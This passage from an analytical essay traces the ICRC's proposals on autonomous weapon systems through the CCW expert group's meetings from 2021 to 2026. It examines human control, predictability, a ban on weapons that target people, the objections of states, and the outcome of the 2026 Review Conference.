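Human control is the purpose of these limits, not a separate rule. The limits on duration, area and scale are meant "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack". The ICRC's November paper described the whole package as a way to ensure that people retain "sufficient human control and judgement". The Group was still arguing over the term "human control". Most delegations wanted it, Bruun reports, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it. The ICRC's approach was tactically sensible because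 states can agree on a maximum area or number of strikes without settling what control means.

The problem with supervision, which has to be "effective", is harder to avoid. Four months before the briefing, General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, doubted that any human could keep up with a swarm of drones, according to Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*. He said a person may have to make the first decision, but the United States needed to discuss how much human involvement was necessary after that.

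### The example of the buses

Maurer asked his audience to imagine a weapon whose sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like vehicles that carry soldiers. The weapon begins to strike every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot stop it. Different rules would address the sensor's response to civilian buses, the wide area of the strikes and the user's inability to stop them.

| Failure | Proposed rule that would stop it |
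|---|---|
| Buses trigger the weapon, and the user could not reasonably have anticipated this | The ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons |
| Buses trigger the weapon, and the user knew that they might | The limit on situations of use, which keeps the weapon away from civilian traffic |
| The weapon strikes one bus after another over a wide area | The limits on duration, area and scale |
| The user cannot intervene | The requirement for supervision and timely deactivation |

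The limits on scale and the supervision requirement would probably save only the later buses. To save the first one, states would need to prohibit the weapon or keep it out of places where buses run.

The two most contested proposals would do little in this case. The ban on anti-personnel weapons would not apply because the weapon targets vehicles, even though it kills the people inside. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would not help either, since a military troop carrier is such an objective and the error lies in identifying one. That restriction would matter if an army moved soldiers in ordinary buses and its enemy programmed a weapon to attack buses. The anti-personnel ban addresses another of Maurer's questions, which was how a weapon would spare injured soldiers when nobody is there to recognise that they are out of the fight.

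### Reception, and the meetings of 2021

Outside experts thought the announcement was important, mainly because of who had made it. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One that it was "potentially game-changing", and pointed to the ICRC's influence on the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security expected it to influence many states. He called the position nuanced because it drew on both the campaigners' views and the American emphasis on existing law. He also predicted that, if the recommendations gained support, states would start arguing over terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

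Campaigners valued the recommendation's structure as much as its call for law. Article 36 noted that an ethics committee of the French defence ministry had also judged some systems unacceptable and others in need of regulation, and hoped states would find they agreed on more than they had realised.

The Group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. The ICRC spoke in all three sessions, according to the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Halfway through the August session the chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, circulated a paper that combined prohibitions with regulations. Writing for Article 36 in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) criticised the paper for not clearly calling for new law and for omitting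 a ban on targeting people. The paper rejected only "fully autonomous weapons" that operate outside any human command, which Moyes thought so implausible that no state would lose anything by renouncing them.

Support for this "two-tier approach" of prohibitions and regulations grew during the year, and delegations seemed to be converging on a ban on weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, though they did not agree on what it would cover. A workshop report for the Council of Delegates (2022), a body of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, later found "significant support" for the ICRC's proposals among states and experts. This is the movement's own assessment, and several major military powers had continued to warn against regulating too early.

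The ICRC proposed that the Sixth Review Conference in December take "a decision to negotiate a new CCW Protocol". In a recorded statement, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, Maurer (2021) asked states to commit to the prohibitions and limits and to start negotiating "a new instrument". He added that the ICRC had no monopoly on solutions. The Group's chair had suggested a political declaration followed by work towards an instrument. India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching, and Russia wanted only to renew the 2019 mandate. The conference did not decide to negotiate a protocol, but it gave the Group a new mandate. The ICRC found the mandate's direction unclear, although the mandate required the Group to take the CCW's existing protocols into account as examples.

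### The objections and the ICRC's replies

The United States had long argued that existing law is enough. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), it called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. In its commentary on the Group's guiding principles (2020), it wanted the Group to clarify what IHL requires by examining how armed forces have used autonomous functions. Russia also considered existing law sufficient.

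The ICRC answered that existing rules "do not hold all the answers", and that without new ones, practices may develop that erode the protections people have now. In its statement for the Group's session of March 2022, it argued that states' persistent disagreement about the role of humans in applying the law showed the need for new rules. This argument has some merit, because states that disagree on this point can hardly all find the law clear. In 2021 the ICRC, Austria and Brazil maintained that IHL requires judgements that people cannot delegate to machines, while France, Japan, Russia and the United States maintained that it does not explicitly require human involvement. A shared interpretation might resolve that dispute without a treaty, but it could not produce a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because part of the ICRC's case for the ban is that existing law does not fully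 address the ethical concern.

The second objection is that autonomy may spare civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives examples such as software that finds civilians in surveillance video, missiles that home in on a target after launch, and anti-tank submunitions that search for armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided. It also cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of bombing until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it. Its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, *Resolution 78/241 "Lethal autonomous weapons systems"*, added that new bans might favour "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk.

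The ICRC objected to how supporters of autonomy compare machines with humans. It argued that people use the weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who choose specific targets and people who let a weapon strike whatever fits a profile. It also argued that autonomy weakens precision, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. The ICRC said its proposals would not stop armed forces from using new technology to aim better.

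Much of the American evidence is compatible with this. A person chose the bridge, and the video software is not a weapon. The submunitions support the American position better, because they find their own targets and are very probably safer for civilians than unguided ones. The ICRC's claim that autonomy weakens precision is therefore too general. But the submunitions attack armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and the ICRC's rules would permit such weapons under limits. The two positions conflict over weapons that target people or operate among civilians, and the American examples offer little evidence about those.

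The third objection was that non-binding measures suffice, and opponents of a treaty proposed several. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Group, proposed compiling good practices, such as conducting operations under a clear chain of command. In 2021 the United States promoted a code of conduct. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework* (2021) proposed that the CCW adopt a framework, and according to Moyes the two countries were seeking a political rather than a legal outcome.

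The ICRC welcomed such measures as a complement to law. In a March 2022 statement, it asked whether they would be precise enough to prevent states from developing weapons that others consider illegal, and whether states would have any recourse if somebody ignored them. The question about precision is not very convincing, since a political declaration can be as detailed as a treaty and a treaty can be vague. Recourse is a better argument for binding rules. So is the stability of law, because a government can abandon a policy much more easily than a treaty obligation. However, the states most opposed to a protocol could stay out of it, a problem the ICRC did not address directly.

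In its statement to the March 2022 session, the ICRC also answered the argument that there was too little evidence of humanitarian harm to justify new rules. (The ICRC's web page dates the session to March 2021, but the text places the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration 154 years in the past, which implies 2022.) It replied that autonomous weapons share their basic mechanism with landmines, a comparison it had already drawn in its 2018 ethics report. The harm from mines is well documented, and states responded with restrictions in the CCW's original mines protocol of 1980 and stricter ones in 1996. A majority of states have also accepted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

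The analogy with mines works best for weapons that wait or roam for a long time, because a mine endangers civilians largely by staying in place after the soldiers have left. It is weaker for a weapon with good sensors that operates for ten minutes under supervision, and the ICRC would still allow some of those to be used against objects. The ban on blinding lasers, which Maurer had cited as a precedent in May 2021, answers the objection more directly because it came before any use.

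## The ICRC's judgement of the states' draft texts from mid-2022

The Group met from 25 to 29 July 2022 to agree its conclusions for the year. Its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, opened the session with a draft. The ICRC saw three areas of common ground in it: compliance with IHL needs human judgement and control that fit the context, some types of autonomous weapon are never acceptable, and states should limit and control the rest. The ICRC's 2021 recommendation had a similar structure. The ICRC regretted that states, in the conclusions they finally accepted, neither acknowledged the specific challenges of these weapons nor gave any direction on dealing with them.

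It also reminded the parties that states created the CCW because the general principles of IHL had not always prevented severe harm from particular weapons. The treaty's preamble refers to the "codification and progressive development" of the law. The reminder is a reasonable reply to states that consider existing law sufficient, since they joined a treaty based on the idea that general rules sometimes need specific ones to supplement them, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons require such rules.

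In *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (March 2023), the ICRC repeated its regret but was more hopeful about the year ahead. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states had just called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument.

### The agreed sentence of May 2023

In May 2023 the Group did agree on a prohibition of sorts. Autonomous weapons, it concluded, "must not be used if they are incapable of being used in compliance" with IHL. The ICRC found four faults in this sentence:

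- It leaves out the ethical concerns, which are greatest for weapons that target people. A gun that could reliably recognise enemy soldiers in an empty area would pass.
- It arguably misses weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances. A weapon that cannot tell an army lorry from a civilian one might be lawful in a desert where only one army drives. It is therefore capable of lawful use, and on a literal reading the sentence does not apply to it in a town either.
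- It covers use and not development, so a state may build a weapon that is unlawful by design.
- It does not name any type of weapon that would be incapable of lawful use. The ICRC thought this was perhaps the most important fault.

On the second and third points, the sentence requires less than legal review under Article 36, which already covers both development and weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances. The fourth fault probably explains why the Group could agree at all, since states that disagree completely about what IHL requires of an autonomous weapon can all accept that an unlawful weapon is unlawful. The ICRC concluded that the sentence "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

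It was also unclear which weapons the conclusions covered. Damico's draft had described autonomous weapons by their function, much as the ICRC does, and many states supported this. The Group could not agree on it and instead used the phrase "weapon systems based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", which is close to the title of its mandate.

The draft had also lost a requirement on predictability. Damico had written that systems must be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable, and most delegations agreed, but the final conclusions omit this. The ICRC explained that the weapons it considers unpredictable include those that learn what to attack while operating, and "perhaps" all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. The first group is fairly narrow, but the second would include weapons whose software a state trains,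 tests and freezes before use. The word "perhaps" left open whether the ICRC wanted to ban those too.

The ICRC viewed the Group's restrictions more favourably. States had agreed that they should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, which are mostly the ICRC's own categories. But these categories don't specify the limits, so a state could comply with a duty to limit duration by setting the limit at a month. The ICRC wanted more specific rules, such as one allowing armed forces to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians.

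### An appeal with a deadline

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked world leaders to start negotiating a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC had been calling for urgency for years, and now it named a deadline. A month later the parties to the CCW gave the Group a mandate that ran to 2026 but covered only the elements of an instrument, so even complete success in Geneva would not have produced a treaty by the deadline.

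The ICRC acknowledged the problem indirectly when the Group met again in March 2024 under a new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. In *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), it called the timeline long and warned against complacency. It was encouraged that 164 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. It also reported that several companies claimed their armed drones could strike autonomously and, in some cases, had already done so in current conflicts. The ICRC said such claims were extremely difficult to verify, but assessed that "the infrastructure does exist".

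The ICRC had said that the 2023 sentence added nothing. It now asked the states in the Group to build on that sentence by specifying which kinds of weapon cannot be used lawfully, which others they should prohibit, and what restrictions the rest need.

### The rolling text in 2025

In den Bosch put the possible elements of an instrument into the rolling text, which he divided into numbered boxes. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a November 2024 version and several revisions made during and after the March 2025 session. By that session, the text restricted the use of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, the proposal that had divided the Group in 2021. Because people are not objects, Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed this as an attempt to address weapons that target people, but it wanted explicit rules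 on such weapons. Removing the restriction would therefore affect the draft's limits on targeting both objects and people.

The ICRC became more favourable to the text over the year. On 12 May Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, told UN consultations held outside the CCW that the text was "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that in September the Group was still arguing about how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. But on the last day of the session, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), read out on their behalf, credited the "expert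 insights" of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations with improving the draft.

The ICRC endorsed this position in November in its *Working paper* (2025), which it submitted to the yearly meeting of the parties in place of a speech. The ICRC agreed with 39 High Contracting Parties that the text was developed enough to negotiate from, and urged them to begin "as soon as possible in 2026". (The other three of the 42 are presumably Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, which supported the statement as observers.) The ICRC was now willing to start from a text without its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

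### What the 2025 position paper adds

The ICRC set out its legal reasoning at much greater length in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which it published in October 2025 and reissued in December with an executive summary and editorial changes. The paper leaves aside the Martens clause, accountability and most of the ethical argument, and focuses on how far IHL alone can regulate these weapons. That was a sensible choice because many states wanted the Group to discuss only IHL.

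On human control, the ICRC's main contribution is to say when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this, and about whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five. The ICRC considers each engagement of a target a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. People must make the assessments that IHL requires, and after activation the weapon selects its targets without them. So the user has to assess every possible strike in advance, whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. This is feasible only if there are few possible outcomes, so the user cannot make a lawful judgement without limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes. The ICRC points to the CCW's amended mines protocol, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

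A state could resist this by defining an attack more broadly. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States are among those that assess the military advantage expected from "the attack as a whole". If a whole deployment counts as one attack, a large overall gain might excuse individual strikes that would be disproportionate by themselves. The ICRC holds that a user must judge the proportionality of each strike separately unless the strikes are related, as when several loitering munitions destroy the radars of one air-defence system.

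The paper also addresses the ICRC's 2019 concern that a state might excuse itself from cancelling an unlawful attack because its weapon made cancellation unfeasible. The ICRC says that feasibility includes what would have been possible with a different weapon. If a slower or remotely controlled weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the commander to choose it.

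The ICRC is a little less strict about supervision than it was in 2021. It now asks that people be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. Self-destruction or neutralisation ends the danger after a time, as it does in some mines, but it cannot stop a mistaken strike before then.

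#### Predictability

The paper distinguishes unpredictability in a weapon's design from unpredictability in its use. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do in the conditions for which it is meant. A weapon that passes this test can still be part of an indiscriminate attack if the user cannot foresee its effects in the place where it is used. Suppose a weapon attacks a certain type of troop carrier. It would be unlawful to activate it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else might trigger it. Users must also know how the sensors work and how bad weather or enemy deception might affect them.

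The required standard is a "reasonable degree of certainty" about the effects, which an autonomous weapon can actually meet. In March 2019 the ICRC had suggested a higher standard, a "high degree of certainty" about the specific target.

The ICRC applies the standard strictly to new technology. It says that weapons which incorporate machine learning, and certain swarms, are "likely" to be unpredictable, which is firmer than the "perhaps" of 2023. It argues that users could predict a swarm's behaviour only as a distribution of probabilities, and that it is difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. This seems hasty, because gunners also predict where shells will land only as a distribution, and the law accepts this if the spread is small enough. The better objection is that nobody may know how wide a swarm's distribution is, particularly when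 an enemy is trying to disrupt the swarm.

#### People as targets

The paper adds examples to the argument that no target profile can recognise everyone who is protected. Some states take a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, take it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to fire.

The ICRC also makes a legal argument that had played little part in its earlier case. IHL prohibits conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness might strike soldiers who are already out of the fight until nobody is left. The ICRC says only that this "may" breach the rule, depending on how a force uses the weapons. The argument is strongest for large-scale attacks, so, like the older arguments, it does not justify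 an absolute ban, and the paper's conclusions return to ethics here.

#### Legal review

The ICRC says that a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon, and that a state must review it again if a change in its functioning affects how it selects or engages targets. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would need a new review after every such change. No armed force could realistically do this, so the duty to review has nearly the same effect as a ban on such weapons.

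The ICRC writes that many of the limits it recommends should already result from a rigorous review. This complicates its case for a treaty, because a government that opposes one could reply that states only need better reviews. The ICRC answers, much as it did in 2022, that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, so rigorous reviewers in two countries may reach different results.

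### The draft of August 2026

The chair's text of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) recorded provisional consensus on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any part of it could still be removed. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the text's first five prohibitions for largely repeating existing IHL and called for a ban on systems that target people. Participants in the same consultation complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

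Support for negotiating on the basis of the text nevertheless grew during the March session, from over 40 states to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In den Bosch told reporters that month that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline for a treaty, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, asking for negotiations to "begin now". They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", that of machines autonomously targeting humans, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

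For the Group's last session, which began on 31 August, the ICRC assessed the chair's draft report paragraph by paragraph. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and listed what states must keep. The list included a ban on using the weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL", detailed measures for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable surroundings, and a requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft thus restored what had been dropped from Damico's draft in 2023.

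But the text did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, as it still had in December. The ICRC proposed a new paragraph to address each omission.

The first paragraph would prohibit developing and using systems that strike in response to people's "presence, proximity or contact", whether because of their design or how they are used. It would also cover any other system whose target profile represents people. In 2021 the ICRC had proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The new wording takes its formula from the law on anti-personnel mines and describes what sets the weapon off instead of whom it harms, which makes it easier to apply. A weapon that recognises tanks stays outside the ban because its profile represents a tank. A weapon that homes in on a soldier's mobile phone would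 probably be covered by the reference to target profiles, although its sensor detects only a signal. The paragraph also covers development, which the ICRC had found missing from the 2023 sentence. It may be narrower than the 2021 ban in one respect, because it uses the Group's term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" where the ICRC had referred to autonomous weapon systems in general.

The second paragraph would restrict use to military objectives by nature. In 2021 this had been only an example of a possible limit. The ICRC was now asking for it as a fixed requirement, after states had taken it out.

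The two paragraphs leave out part of the ICRC's 2021 position. The ICRC did not propose a separate ban on developing unpredictable weapons, or a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It accepted the draft's ban on using unpredictable weapons, although in 2023 it had criticised the Group for covering only use. Asking for less made sense while any state could reopen the text, and the ICRC said that the eventual treaty would need further elements. The risk was that opponents would treat this baseline as the most they had to accept.

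The Group did not preserve even the baseline. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose writer favours a treaty, calls the report adopted on 4 September "heavily watered-down". The Group's report kept some useful measures. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, these include a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and precautions against people trusting the machine too much. But the same article reports that the ICRC told the Review Conference that the Group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. The ICRC noted that the ban on unpredictable weapons had been left out despite wide support, and now listed it as unfinished business alongside the ban on targeting people.

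### The Seventh Review Conference

States came to the conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 with incompatible plans for the Group. 日本時事新聞 compared those plans with the decision in the final document, which the UN's disarmament office had posted as adopted.

| Plan | What the Group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
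| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that states could put a non-binding instrument into practice at once and revise it as technology changed. According to Løvold, a clear majority early in the week backed the proposal for a protocol by 2028, but its supporters then weakened it step by step in closed meetings to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". An hour and a half later, "elaborate"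 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The decision goes further than the Group's previous mandate, which was to formulate elements. The Group must now write the instrument itself, based on the September elements, which the conference endorsed. It must explain how IHL applies to these weapons, consider whether that law needs codifying and developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The ICRC's two paragraphs could return as part of developing the law, but the Group works by consensus, so any state can keep them out of the text or block a recommendation to adopt a protocol.

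The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but took some comfort from the overwhelming majority that had spoken in favour of negotiations. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which decides by vote, 163 states had also supported a resolution on 29 October calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Nine states abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Group begins work on the instrument on 1 March 2027.
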